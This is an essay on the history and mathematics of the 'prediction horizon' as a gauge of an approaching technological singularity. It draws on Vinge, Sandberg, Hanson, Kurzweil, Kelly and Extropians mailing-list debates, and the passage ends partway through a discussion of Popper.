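# The prediction horizon as a measure of an approaching technological singularity

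## The singularity and the idea of a wall to prediction

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological change, usually through machines smarter than people, transforms human affairs so much that they no longer follow past patterns. The idea goes back to the 1950s, and the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave it its present name in 1982.

Some people who expect a singularity believe that the distance ahead at which people can foresee technology is shrinking, and that it should fall to almost nothing as the singularity arrives. Its present length would then show roughly how near the singularity is. For example, if forecasters could see fifty years ahead in 1950 but can see only ten years ahead now, someone with this view would take the decline as a sign that the singularity is coming fairly soon.

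### Trends, breaks and horizons

Most technology forecasting starts from trend extrapolation, in which the forecaster measures how some quantity has changed in the past and continues the curve. The usual example, which LessWrong's *Technological forecasting* also uses, is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If the law holds, a chip made twenty years from now, after ten doublings, should carry 1,024 times as many transistors as one made today, and a chip made forty years from now about a million times as many. But the early part of an exponential curve looks just like the early part of a logistic curve, an S-shaped path that flattens out below a ceiling. Forecasters often cannot tell from the data so far which curve a technology is following, and real exponential trends tend to end.

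A discontinuity occurs when a technology or a society departs sharply from its earlier trend. If solar panels got a tenth cheaper every year for decades and then lost nine tenths of their price in a single year, that would be a discontinuity, and everyone who had extended the old trend would be wrong. A singularity would be among the largest discontinuities because it would break the trends in nearly everything together. Most discontinuities would be much smaller, such as a new material that upsets one industry but leaves trends elsewhere unchanged.

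A forecast's lead time is the interval between when it is made and the date it is about. The prediction horizon is the longest lead time at which forecasts of a given kind still meet a given standard of accuracy. If chip forecasters count a forecast as good when it lands within a factor of two of the truth, and they can do this up to fifteen years ahead but no further, their prediction horizon is fifteen years for that quantity and standard. The horizon would probably be shorter if the standard were accuracy to within ten percent, or if the question were what people will use the chips for. A prediction wall is the horizon pictured as a sharp barrier beyond which no forecasts are useful. Writers on the singularity mostly treat "wall" and "horizon" as synonyms, and they seldom specify the kind of forecast or the standard.

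### Nine meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a graph goes to infinity and stops giving meaningful results, as the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Singularity* explains. The standard physical example is the center of a black hole. Writers on the technological singularity have borrowed different parts of this picture. In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), Anders Sandberg, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, found nine meanings in use.

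| Meaning | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the making of still better technology |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves, in a strong feedback loop |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Minds smarter than human ones appear |
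| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict from what people now know |
| Phase transition | The world shifts to new forms of organization, for instance with AI succeeding humanity |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes |
| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-curve, and the singularity is where it stops speeding up and starts to slow |
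| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field reaches infinity in a finite time |

Sandberg classified Vinge's best-known essay under "prediction horizon", though he noted that it mixes several meanings of "singularity". He thought three groupings stood out in the literature: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence.

Technology could accelerate for a century along curves that forecasters follow without difficulty, which would be a singularity in the sense of accelerating change but would not shrink the prediction horizon. The other meanings of "singularity" describe something that happens in the world, whereas a prediction horizon also depends on who is forecasting and what they know. Sandberg's definition includes this dependence in the phrase "our current limited knowledge and experience". When he reviewed mathematical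 models, he concentrated on the meanings that involve growth, and he did not count the prediction horizon among them.

His definition also joins two different causes with an "or". Rapid change makes prediction fail because too much happens each year, so even a short-range forecast has to account for many new developments. Ordinary forecasts should then get worse gradually as change speeds up. Superhuman intelligence makes prediction fail because the important decisions pass to minds that the forecaster cannot model. That gives no obvious reason to expect forecasts to get worse in advance, and they might stay good until the day those minds arrive.

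The meaning closest to the mathematics is infinite progress, and it is worth seeing how it works, because people often assume that a prediction wall requires it. Sandberg discusses a simple equation for the growth of knowledge, X:

X′(t) = g·X(t)^φ

Here X′ is the rate at which knowledge grows, g is a constant, and φ describes how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ equals 1, knowledge grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals and remaining finite at every date. If φ is greater than 1, knowledge reaches infinity at a definite date. With φ = 2, the solution is X = 1/(g(T − t)), where T is that date. Forty years before T, the next doubling takes twenty years, the one after it ten, then five, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into the forty years.

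Sandberg says that few people, if any, believe a real quantity will become infinite at a finite time T, but he still thinks equations that predict this deserve study. Such a model can fit the record well for a long time and then fail near T because a factor it leaves out takes over. Sandberg quotes other researchers who describe singularities as idealizations that "foreshadow an important transition". Even in the mathematical version, then, T can sensibly be read as the approximate date when the model stops working, and nothing has to become infinite.

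### Where the wall came from

The oldest text in the history of the idea is a recollection by Stanislaw Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, of a conversation about accelerating technology with his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, who had died in February 1957. Ulam wrote that technology seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The report is a single sentence, in Ulam's words rather than von Neumann's. It appears among other recollections of von Neumann's talk, right after his worry that people might one day lose interest in science.

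Later writers often cite von Neumann's remark as the origin of the prediction wall, but it doesn't quite support that, because it concerns what will happen to human affairs, not what anyone can foresee. There is a hint of a connection a page later, where Ulam writes that von Neumann's enormous knowledge of history shaped his political forecasts through "a sort of analytic continuation". In mathematics, analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it was first defined, and a singularity is a point that such an extension cannot cover. But Ulam did not draw the link, and there is no way to know whether von Neumann did.

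Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, made prediction central to the idea of the singularity. The *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces his account. On a scientific panel in 1982, it struck him that if people ever built a machine as intelligent as a human, things would soon be very different. The creative impetus would no longer come from us, so the outcome would be "in some sense unknowable". He then wrote a 900-word column for the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists the column as his first attempt at the subject in print.

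In the column, he wrote that history would reach a point as hard to see into as the "knotted space-time" in the middle of a black hole. The singularity already troubled a number of science fiction writers, he wrote, because it made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. He argued that to set a story more than a century ahead, a writer needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

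Vinge thought that he and von Neumann both expected an unknowable situation, although Ulam's sentence does not go that far. In his account, they differed on the cause: von Neumann was thinking of ordinary technological progress carried to an extreme, whereas Vinge thought the fundamental cause was the creation of something smarter than human.

The idea of a wall appears ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. It might come through computers that "wake up", large networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. He argued for a break in history by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans solve many problems thousands of times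 faster because they can try things out in their heads. Minds that could do the same at much higher speeds would differ from us as much as we differ from other animals, and they would build still smarter minds in even less time. He wrote that beyond that point "our models must be discarded".

Vinge thought that science fiction writers might have been the first to feel the effect. Writers of "hard" science fiction, which tries to respect real science, have to tell specific stories about what technology may do. More and more of them, he wrote, "felt an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unimaginable millions of years away, but now even an empire spanning a few planets seemed to lie in the post-human era.

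A writer sets her story in, say, 2100 and asks what computers will be like by then. If she extrapolates the growth in hardware, machines become as capable as a human brain well before that date. Those machines would have helped to build smarter ones, which would be running things by the time her plot begins. She runs into the wall because she cannot write convincing characters who are much cleverer than she is.

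A writer reaches the wall to prediction only by trusting the extrapolation that leads to it, and Vinge based his own thirty-year estimate largely on what he called the "amazingly steady" curve of computer hardware. He was confident about that trend but despaired of predicting its consequences. The wall moved from millions of years away to a few decades away because writers changed their minds about when superhuman intelligence would arrive, not because anyone had checked old forecasts and found that they were failing at ever shorter lead times.

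The experience of science fiction writers is thin evidence for a wall to prediction. Vinge gave no count of authors or stories, and the problem he described is partly one of storytelling. He told the magazine Strange Horizons that even an interstellar civilization from before a singularity was hard to make plausible. The SF Encyclopedia lists ways authors have got around the problem, such as showing the change through animals or people it has passed by, or ending the story just before the takeoff. In Vinge's own novel *Marooned in Realtime*, the characters skip over the singularity in suspended animation. All these devices give readers someone they can understand. A forecaster estimating the price of electricity in 2060 doesn't need such a character, and may be able to say something useful where a novelist cannot.

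Accounts differ on how much can be known about what lies beyond the wall, and so do Vinge's own statements. The journalist Kevin Kelly recorded him saying he chose the name because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point", a remark that Elon University reprints in its profile of him. The notes for Vinge's *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* contain a milder claim, that what follows the singularity is intrinsically less knowable than what followed earlier advances. Many people have disputed the stronger claim. The milder one is more useful for treating foresight as a gauge, because "less knowable" is a matter of degree and can in principle be measured.

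By 1998 the wall was one of several rival definitions. Sandberg had at that time a shorter list, which the Australian writer Damien Broderick passed on that year in a discussion of Vinge's essay. It had three versions of the singularity:

- the Transcension, in which people turn into something completely different and unknowable, by augmenting themselves or by moving their minds into computers
- the Inflexion Point, where the S-curve of progress tips over and begins to slow
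- "the Wall, or Prediction Horizon", a date beyond which events become too strange for people to foresee or make much sense of

Broderick took Vinge to mean just a barrier to confident prediction. Vinge replied that this wall was part of what he had wanted to convey. He had borrowed the word "singularity" from general relativity and mathematical modeling, where it suggests a point where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description must replace it. He was not claiming that anything would become infinite.

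The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred the metaphor of a "surge" to that of a "wall" in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), an exchange with the philosopher Max More. He said that a wall implied infinite change, as at a mathematical singularity, whereas in a surge change is exponential but always finite, and only looks infinite to someone who can't keep up. He also argued that people would enhance themselves with the same technology, so at every moment somebody, if perhaps only a superintelligence, could comprehend the changes. Kurzweil is right that exponential growth has no built-in barrier. But Vinge's wall depends on the arrival of minds that we cannot model, not on a growth rate, and such minds could arrive during ordinary exponential growth.

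### From a wall to a gauge

The first step toward measuring the distance to the wall is in Vinge's 1993 essay, where he asked how people would notice the singularity approaching. He wrote that "we should see more symptoms" over time. He expected people in other creative fields to run into the science fiction writers' difficulty, and automation to reach increasingly high-level jobs. He also expected radical ideas to become commonplace ever faster. When he began writing, it was easy to think of ideas that took decades to reach the wider culture, but by 1993 the delay seemed closer to eighteen months. He joked that he might just be losing his imagination with age, which is a fair objection to this kind of evidence. He did not use the symptoms to estimate the singularity's date, which he had already estimated from hardware.

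Two years later, in *The Millennium Clock*, the computer designer Danny Hillis (1995) wrote that the future seemed to have been "shrinking one year, per year, for my entire life". He recalled that the year 2000 had been a long way off in his childhood, and that three decades later the future people thought about had still not moved past it. He connected this with graphs of population, carbon dioxide, internet addresses and computer memory per dollar, which all seemed to soar toward a point just after the turn of the century that he called "The Singularity".

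Hillis himself saw a rival explanation, which was that the three zeros in the year 2000 made it a convenient barrier for the imagination. Any barrier at a fixed date gets a year closer every year. He was also describing how far ahead people bother to think, which is different from how far ahead they can predict. A society might stop planning beyond 2000 even if its forecasters could still make predictions past that date.

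Much of the later discussion took place on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to use technology to outgrow human limits. In July 1998 the economist Robin Hanson argued there that insight into the future improves gradually and that he saw no point beyond which we know nothing. Eugene Leitl (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, answered that it was dangerous to believe in useful forecasts across decades of dramatic growth, but that he could take "the shrinking window of predictability" into account in his own planning. Leitl treated the shrinkage as a known fact, gave no measurement of it, and did not use it to estimate how near the singularity was.

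Another member of the list, Adrian Tymes, came much closer to doing so in October 2000. He understood the singularity as the point where no one can make reasonable predictions about the future. He reported that most of his friends had already given up trying to predict their personal lives or the available technology even one or two years ahead. He was tempted to take this short prediction horizon as proof that the singularity had begun, but he didn't.

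Sandberg (2000), in *Re: Incomplete Singularity*, replied that such people were giving up their own rationality, since an unpredictable future still calls for planning. Tymes's friends had stopped making forecasts, which shows that they had lost confidence, or perhaps interest, but not that they had lost the ability to predict. Showing a loss of ability would take a record of forecasts they had got wrong.

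The idea has since spread beyond the old mailing list. RedShark News' *Technological event horizon*, an undated article from a site about video technology, claims that the threshold beyond which the future has no predictable shape is "closer than ever" and asks whether a singularity might be near. As an example, it says that in December 2019 the consensus was that a hard problem with GANs, a type of image-generating program, would take a decade or more to solve, but that researchers had largely solved it by February 2020. Unlike Tymes, the article gives a forecast that can be compared with its result. However, this is a single case, picked because it was startling, and the article does not name the problem.

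The same author makes an exception for the question of whether video will reach 16K resolution, which he considers easy because the answer only requires more of what already exists. This implies that the horizon has different lengths for different questions, so "closer than ever" is hard to interpret without knowing which questions he means.

Ben Wheatley (2022), in *Not a Singularity but an Event Horizon*, proposed something closer to a test. He disliked the word "singularity" because in physics it usually means that the theory is missing something. He preferred "event horizon", after the boundary around a black hole that nothing inside can escape. The AI event horizon is "always ahead, yet getting ever closer", and one can't predict what lies beyond it. Its distance depends on how closely a person follows the field. Wheatley had met software developers who were surprised by a feature of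 Google Translate a decade after it was first demonstrated. To find an upper limit on the distance, he imagined someone who consumes all public information on a topic, and asked whether that person, after reading about it at bedtime, would be surprised in the morning by what had happened overnight.

The question rules out simple ignorance as an explanation, which is an improvement. But surprise at the day's news is a weak sign of a short horizon. A meteorologist can be surprised by a thunderstorm and still be right that July will be warmer than January. Similarly, an avid reader of AI news may fail to guess tomorrow's product launches and still predict fairly well how capable AI systems will be in two years.

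Writers disagreed about how the distance to the horizon should shrink. Hillis described it as shrinking by exactly one year per year. In a mailing-list post of October 1997, the programmer Hal Finney distrusted what he called the "20-year prediction horizon", because people tend to put their wonders just beyond what they can foresee. In his experience, the singularity always stayed about the same distance away. Michael Lorrey (1997) replied in *Re: The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario* that the limit of the knowable would keep shrinking as things sped up, but by less and less, until it settled at a fixed length of time, and that people living through the change would never notice a singularity. Sandberg told Tymes that the horizon would always recede, with very short distances in time for those close to it.

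More set out the choice most clearly in his exchange with Kurzweil. He said that faster progress means we can see fewer years ahead, but that the horizon also moves further out as we advance. He suggested splitting the definition in two, with one version tied to a particular date and another in which the horizon keeps moving. Under the first definition, a horizon of ten years means that the singularity is ten years away, but under the second it may only mean that technology is changing quickly.

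## What the distance to the wall could mean

More's two definitions leave out a third possibility, in which the length of the horizon depends on the speed of change. If so, a ten-year horizon might mean that the singularity is twenty years away, or a hundred, or that there won't be one. Working out which requires a quantitative definition of the horizon.

### Defining the horizon

Ecologists, who forecast things like fish stocks and disease outbreaks, can measure how far ahead their forecasts remain useful by setting a minimum standard for a useful forecast, as Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues explain in *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants* (2015). For technology, let H(t) be the longest lead time at which forecasts made at time t beat a baseline by a stated margin. The baseline might be "no change", and the margin errors at least 20 percent smaller.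 If forecasts of battery prices made in 2010 meet that standard for every year through 2022 and fail it afterwards, H(2010) is twelve years.

The prediction horizon can depend heavily on the choice of baseline. Someone who extrapolates Moore's law will beat a baseline of "no change" for as long as the law holds, so her horizon could be decades long. Against a baseline of "the old trend continues", her horizon is zero, because she is making the same forecast.

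The horizon also depends on how much error is acceptable. In one simulation, Petchey and colleagues forecast the size of a chaotic animal population and counted forecasts as useful while their correlation with the true numbers stayed above 0.5, a threshold they call arbitrary. The correlation started near 1 and dropped to near zero within thirty generations. They also stress that forecasts fail at different times, so any single figure for a horizon is an average with a spread around it.

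### Three ways the horizon could move

With a fixed-date wall, forecasts are good up to some date S and useless beyond it:

H = S − t

The horizon falls by one year per year, and adding its length to today's date gives S.

With a fixed-distance limit, H is the same number of years at every date. Chaos is one way to get such a limit. In a chaotic system a small initial error δ grows exponentially at some rate λ until it exceeds the forecaster's tolerance, Δ, which gives a horizon of roughly

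H = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Suppose errors double every two years. A forecaster who starts with an error of 1 percent and tolerates 32 percent can predict five doublings ahead, or ten years. Halving her initial error gains her only two more years. The formula does not include the calendar date, so her horizon would be ten years in both 1950 and 2050. She could learn nothing about a singularity from its length.

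A rate-limited horizon covers a fixed amount of change, K. Imagine someone who can anticipate the next hundred important inventions but nothing after them. If ten arrive each year, she can see ten years ahead, and if fifty arrive each year, she can see two. When the rate of change r varies, the horizon is the lead time over which the change adds up to K:

∫ r(u) du = K, with u running from t to t + H

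How H behaves depends on how r grows. Under hyperbolic growth, the rate is r(u) = C/(S − u), which goes to infinity at S. The integral then gives

C · ln[(S − t)/(S − t − H)] = K

and solving for H gives

H = (S − t)(1 − e^(−K/C))

The horizon is a constant fraction of the time left until S. If the fraction is one half, forecasters can predict twenty years ahead when S is forty years away, and one year ahead when S is two years away.

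This law follows from the knowledge-growth equation that Sandberg discussed, X′ = g·X^φ. With φ = 2, knowledge grows at a proportional rate of 1/(S − t), so C equals 1. A forecaster who can predict events until knowledge doubles has K = ln 2, and her horizon is half the time remaining until S. Other values of φ above 1 change only C.

A real process would presumably stop following the curve before S. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Korotayev (2018) found that very simple functions fit the growth of complexity on Earth over billions of years surprisingly well, with a singular date in this century. He thought that date was more likely to be an inflection point, after which change slows. In that case a rate-limited horizon would shrink for a long time, stop short of zero and then lengthen again.

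Under exponential growth, the rate starts at r today and grows by a proportion g each year. The change over the next H years is (r/g)(e^(gH) − 1), and setting this equal to K gives

H = (1/g) ln(1 + gK/r)

As r rises, H shrinks but never reaches zero, because the logarithm of a number above 1 is always positive. Once change is very fast, H is close to K/r, so the horizon roughly halves each time the rate of change doubles.

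Whether the prediction horizon shrinks during exponential growth can depend on the unit used to count change. Under Moore's law, transistor counts double at a steady pace, so a forecaster who can always see five doublings ahead can always see ten years ahead. If she can instead foresee only the next hundred new uses for chips, and those uses arrive faster every year, her horizon in years shrinks.

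### What two readings can tell

Suppose the horizon measured 20 years in 1990 and 10 years in 2010 (these numbers are invented). The two readings would rule out a fixed-distance limit, because the horizon fell. They would also rule out a pure fixed-date wall, because with such a wall the horizon would have fallen by 20 years instead of 10.

If growth is hyperbolic, the time left must have halved along with the horizon, from forty years to twenty, so S is 2030.

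If growth is exponential, the rate of change grows by some factor x every ten years. The 1990 reading requires 1 + gK/r to equal x². By 2010 the rate has grown by a factor of x², so the later reading requires 1 + (x² − 1)/x² to equal x. Together these give x³ − 2x² + 1 = 0, whose only solution above 1 is about 1.618. The rate of change therefore grows by about 4.9 percent a year and doubles every 14.4 years. The horizon keeps shrinking, but there is no singularity in 2030 or at any other date.

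| Year | Horizon under hyperbolic growth | Horizon under exponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 20 years | 20 years |
| 2000 | 15 years | 14.4 years |
| 2010 | 10 years | 10 years |
| 2020 | 5 years | 6.7 years |
| 2030 | 0 | 4.4 years |
| 2050 | no value | 1.8 years |

A third measurement would help distinguish the curves only if it were accurate. The curves differ by about seven months in 2000 and by less than two years even in 2020. These gaps are small for a quantity that depends on an arbitrary threshold and varies from forecast to forecast. The curves are far apart only in the last few years before the supposed singularity.

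A single reading is much less informative. If we knew only that the horizon was ten years in 2010, a fixed-date wall would put the singularity in 2020. Hyperbolic growth would put it in 2030 if the horizon covers half of the remaining time, and in 2110 if it covers a tenth.

### Hanson's special date

These models rest on the assumption that a wall is a coherent idea. Hanson challenged Leitl on this assumption in July 1998. He argued that predicting at time A what will happen at a later time B gets harder as the gap grows, whatever the dates are. Believers in a singularity, he said, make the much stronger claim that there is a special time S, and that forecasts face an extra difficulty when S falls between A and B. Hanson wanted arguments for this extra difficulty, but felt he was only being reminded repeatedly that prediction is hard.

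His formulation suggests a test: compare forecasts with the same lead time. If S is 2030, a ten-year forecast made in 2025 crosses it but one made in 2015 doesn't, so the later forecast should be much worse. If ten-year forecasts get only slightly worse each decade, that points to accelerating change and doesn't support a special date.

A wall would become noticeable only once it was closer than the ordinary limit on forecasts. Suppose that ordinary difficulties limit forecasts to twenty years and there is a wall at 2030. The horizon is then whichever is shorter, twenty years or the time left until 2030. It stays at twenty years until 2010, then falls by one year per year. Someone measuring the horizon in 1995 would have found no trace of the wall.

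Leitl answered that the range of possible developments suddenly grows so large that a forecaster can no longer assign a probability to each branch. He also thought that a god was incomprehensible by definition, since a posthuman whose actions he could predict would be no different from a wind-up toy. Hanson replied that there is a vast range between a wind-up toy and something incomprehensible, and asked why, on that definition, anyone should expect there to be gods at all. Hanson seems right. Leitl got the extra difficulty by defining gods as incomprehensible, which leaves open whether anything will ever fit the definition.

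An exchange from the previous October offers a better argument. Ramez Naam had objected to the word "singularity", arguing that prediction gets gradually harder the further ahead we look, as if into an "event fog". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was working on the design of self-improving AI, replied that after a few rounds of self-enhancement a superintelligence would be so deep in the fog that the gradual change would hardly matter.

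The rate-limited model explains this reply. Suppose that forecasters can see through 20 units of change, and that change proceeds at one unit a year until S and then jumps to 1,000 units a year. Ten years before S, they can see the ten units that come before S and another ten that will take less than four days, so their horizon is ten years and a few days away. The fog is as gradual as Naam said when measured in units of change, but it is nearly a wall when measured in years. This provides the extra difficulty that Hanson asked for without assuming that anything is incomprehensible. However, it does assume a very abrupt jump in the pace of change, which Yudkowsky also assumed and Hanson doubted.

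### Whose horizon?

The length of the horizon also depends on who is forecasting. In August 1997, in a mailing-list thread called "Black Goo", Dan Clemmensen defined the singularity as the point "past which prediction becomes meaningless". The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied that this made it "observer-moment relative". If he could make some meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, then for him the singularity would not occur, however explosively computing power grew. He suggested calling Clemmensen's concept "the horizon" and keeping "singularity" for the explosive change itself. Another list member, who signed as Wax, asked how anyone who expects change to keep accelerating indefinitely could single out one moment as the singularity, which is not possible if growth is exponential.

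A year later, for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did. One of them, the transhumanist writer Alexander Chislenko, proposed the term "Concept Horizon". He preferred it to "singularity" because it implies an observer, many possible points of entry and an "ever-elusive position". He thought most people could already no longer follow where technology was going, and that many had never tried. Large research organizations, however, might build increasingly accurate models.

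Chislenko also noticed that people pay most attention to whichever quantity is about to peak. They had worried about population until its growth slowed, then about energy consumption, then about expansion into space, and by 1998 about computer memory and speed. If he was right, readings of the horizon from different decades are hard to compare, because both the forecasters and the things they forecast have changed.

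Vinge, whose original "opaque wall" blocked the view of ordinary humans, agreed that a person who became greater than human would see the singularity as more of a horizon. But he kept his own term, partly because "horizon" reminded him of past technological changes, which flexible human minds had absorbed. He expected a change more like the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. He also thought "horizon" wrongly suggested that the same person arrives on the other side. It would be odd, for example, to describe an embryo's development into a child as the embryo moving past its horizon.

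Lorrey took the relativity furthest in September 1998, when he argued that the singularity is the limit of any person's vision of the future and that nobody will ever reach it. He reasoned that technology speeds up but also makes people more intelligent, so their foresight expands to compensate. In the exponential formula, K then grows along with r. If both grow at the same rate, K/r stays constant, so the horizon H stays at a fixed distance even as technology speeds up. This requires foresight to keep pace exactly, and Lorrey offered no evidence that it does.

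Foresight can improve even when the thing being predicted doesn't slow down. Petchey and colleagues note that the horizon for weather forecasts has lengthened over the past decades because of faster computers and better methods.

Another list member, den Otter, objected to Lorrey that if the singularity means the emergence of superintelligence, it will be a real event at a fixed time, for example thirty years away. Both can be right because they describe different observers. *The event horizon is near*, a blog post, compares this to a black hole, whose event horizon looks like a singularity to someone watching from a fixed position but always appears further down to someone falling in. A person who stays unenhanced might face a wall at a fixed date, while someone who is upgraded along the way sees a horizon that stays the same distance ahead. Anyone using the horizon as a gauge has to choose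 one of these observers and keep to it.

### Why it always looks near

On a graph with ordinary axes, an exponential curve seems to go vertical at its right-hand end. Kevin Kelly argued that this is an illusion in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay on his website The Technium. In images by Philip Winston, included in an update to the essay, a curve of progress appears to go vertical thirty years from now. Extending the graph by ten years flattens that part of the curve and makes the new end look vertical instead. On a logarithmic scale the curve is a straight line, so no point on it stands out.

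Kelly also criticized a chart from Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* that plots the time between major events against how long ago they happened, with both axes logarithmic. The time axis of such a chart runs back from the present in tenfold steps, so the line must head toward zero at whatever date its maker treats as the present. Kelly remarked that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have put the singularity in 1800. (Franklin had been dead for ten years, but the point stands.)

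The horizon can produce the same illusion. In the invented example with exponential growth, forecasters might take the horizon's current length and rate of decline and extend a straight line to zero. In 2010 they would predict a singularity in 2036, in 2030 they would predict 2053, and in 2050 they would predict 2072. The predicted date would always stay a little over twenty years ahead, much as Finney complained that it did.

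Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agreed that exponential growth is smooth and that nobody should extend a line on a chart with a logarithmic time axis. But he thought smooth growth could still transform the world once it reached a high enough level. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, doubled from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 and then to 40,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the internet was doubling from 10 million nodes to 20 million and then to 40 million, with far greater consequences even though the curve looked the same.

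This is a good answer to Kelly, but it doesn't support using the prediction horizon as a gauge. An exponential curve does reach a level that matters, such as enough computing power to match a human brain, on a particular date. But forecasters calculate that date from the level and the growth rate, without using the length of the horizon.

In a 2026 comment on Kelly's newsletter, a reader pointed out another gap in his argument. Some transitions are sudden even though the quantity behind them changes smoothly, so the lack of a point on the curve with a special rate of change is little evidence against a sudden transition. Someone who appears to be Kelly conceded this in a reply and added that such a transition could come "any day now". Water, for example, cools steadily and then freezes. A fixed-date wall could therefore exist even if growth is smoothly exponential, and nothing in the growth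 curve would indicate its date.

### Unknown odds and unimagined outcomes

A forecaster can fail because she doesn't know how likely the possible outcomes are, or because she never thought of the outcome that happens. H(t) mostly measures the first kind of failure.

Hanson asked Leitl whether forecasts about 2098 made in 1998 would be no more accurate than forecasts made in 1898. Leitl said "Essentially, yes", if a singularity happened in between, because then nothing could be safely ruled out except violations of physical law. Hanson replied that a forecaster only has to give a higher probability to what turns out to be true, without ruling anything out. He listed six things about his descendants in 2098 that both he and an ancestor could estimate, including their number, lifespan and main religion.

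Hanson added that the later forecast could be better even if it was less certain. Suppose the ancestor gives a 1 percent chance that people in 2098 typically live past 150, while Hanson, knowing more biology, gives 10 percent. Because his forecast is more spread out, he might well feel that the future has become harder to see. But if people do live past 150, he gave the correct outcome ten times the probability his ancestor did. If they don't, his forecast was only slightly worse, since he gave that outcome 90 percent and his ancestor gave it 99. People can therefore feel more uncertain about the future even if the prediction horizon is staying the same or lengthening.

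People in 1798 couldn't predict 1898, and people in 1898 couldn't predict 1998, but another participant, Damien Sullivan, thought Vinge feared something else, "being unable to imagine possibilities at all". Sullivan wrote that science fiction writers are expected to be wrong about the future and only have a problem when they can't project one.

Whether unimagined outcomes spoil a forecast depends on the question. If someone in 1898 had listed the ways office workers might write letters a century later, the list would not have included the word processor. But if the question had been how many calculations per second the fastest machine would perform, the true answer, about a trillion, would have been somewhere on the scale, and a forecaster could have given it a small probability without imagining a microchip. So a horizon measured with numerical questions could remain long even when novelists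 could not imagine the future at all. Yet even a numerical question can stop making sense. Another of Hanson's questions concerned the body mass of his descendants, which would have no clear answer if they had moved into computers.

Sullivan doubted that any outcome was in principle beyond human understanding. Given enough memory, a person can carry out any computation that a computer can, so he thought we could eventually understand a machine's mind. He admitted, though, that by the time we understood a superintelligence in detail, the understanding might be obsolete. A historian would find that delay merely annoying, but a forecaster would have failed, because a prediction is useless after the event.

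### The year 2000

Hillis's remark that the future had been shrinking by one year per year is a good case for testing these definitions. The remark predates his 1995 article. The Long Now Foundation's *the clock and library projects* quotes a 1993 version, in which he proposed building a giant clock to get people to think past "the mental barrier of the Millennium".

Taken literally, one year per year is the mark of a fixed date, and accelerating change alone cannot produce it. The slope of any rate-limited horizon is

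dH/dt = r(t)/r(t + H) − 1

If change will be twice as fast at the horizon as it is today, the horizon shrinks by half a year per year. For it to shrink by a full year per year, change at the horizon would have to be infinitely fast. Hillis's description fits a wall at a fixed date much better than it fits acceleration, but this is weak evidence because he was speaking loosely and hadn't measured anything.

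His two candidate explanations for the date were the year 2000 itself and a singularity soon after it. During the 1990s, these predicted almost the same thing, but their predictions differed for the years after 2000. If the barrier was only a round number, it would disappear and people would look as far ahead as they used to, whereas nobody would be able to see beyond a singularity. After 2000, people began talking about 2030 and 2050 instead, though some had started earlier. Brand (1999), in *The Singularity*, reported that some enthusiasts already had a consensus date for the singularity of around 2035.

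Hillis had noticed a limit on attention, though, and no one had compared forecasts with outcomes, so his observation doesn't count as a prediction horizon under the definition of H(t).

Brand, who worked with Hillis on the clock, thought the prospect of a singularity alone was enough to change people's behavior. They had begun to speak of the near future in months and the distant future in years, and to treat anything decades away as unknowable. If he was right, belief in a wall can shorten the attention horizon even when long-range forecasts would have worked.

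## Does a shrinking horizon show that a discontinuity is near?

Suppose that someone compares old forecasts with what happened and finds that the prediction horizon really has shrunk, say from twenty years to ten. To conclude that a discontinuity is near, she needs three premises:

1. An approaching discontinuity shortens foresight.
2. Little else shortens foresight as much.
3. The shortening comes early enough to serve as a warning.

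Most of the published debate is about whether a coming discontinuity would shorten foresight at all. One reason to think it would is that nobody can predict new knowledge, which seems to be arriving ever faster. The other, Vinge's, is that nobody can predict minds much smarter than their own.

### Predicting new knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history. His targets were thinkers such as Marx, who claimed to have found laws of historical development. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, sets out Popper's own summary of the argument, which begins like this:

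- The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
- No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
- Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper thought that if you could say today what scientists will discover tomorrow, you would already have made the discovery. McDonough's example is the economist Thomas Malthus, who expected population to outgrow the food supply and cause mass starvation. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about producing food, managing land and limiting births.

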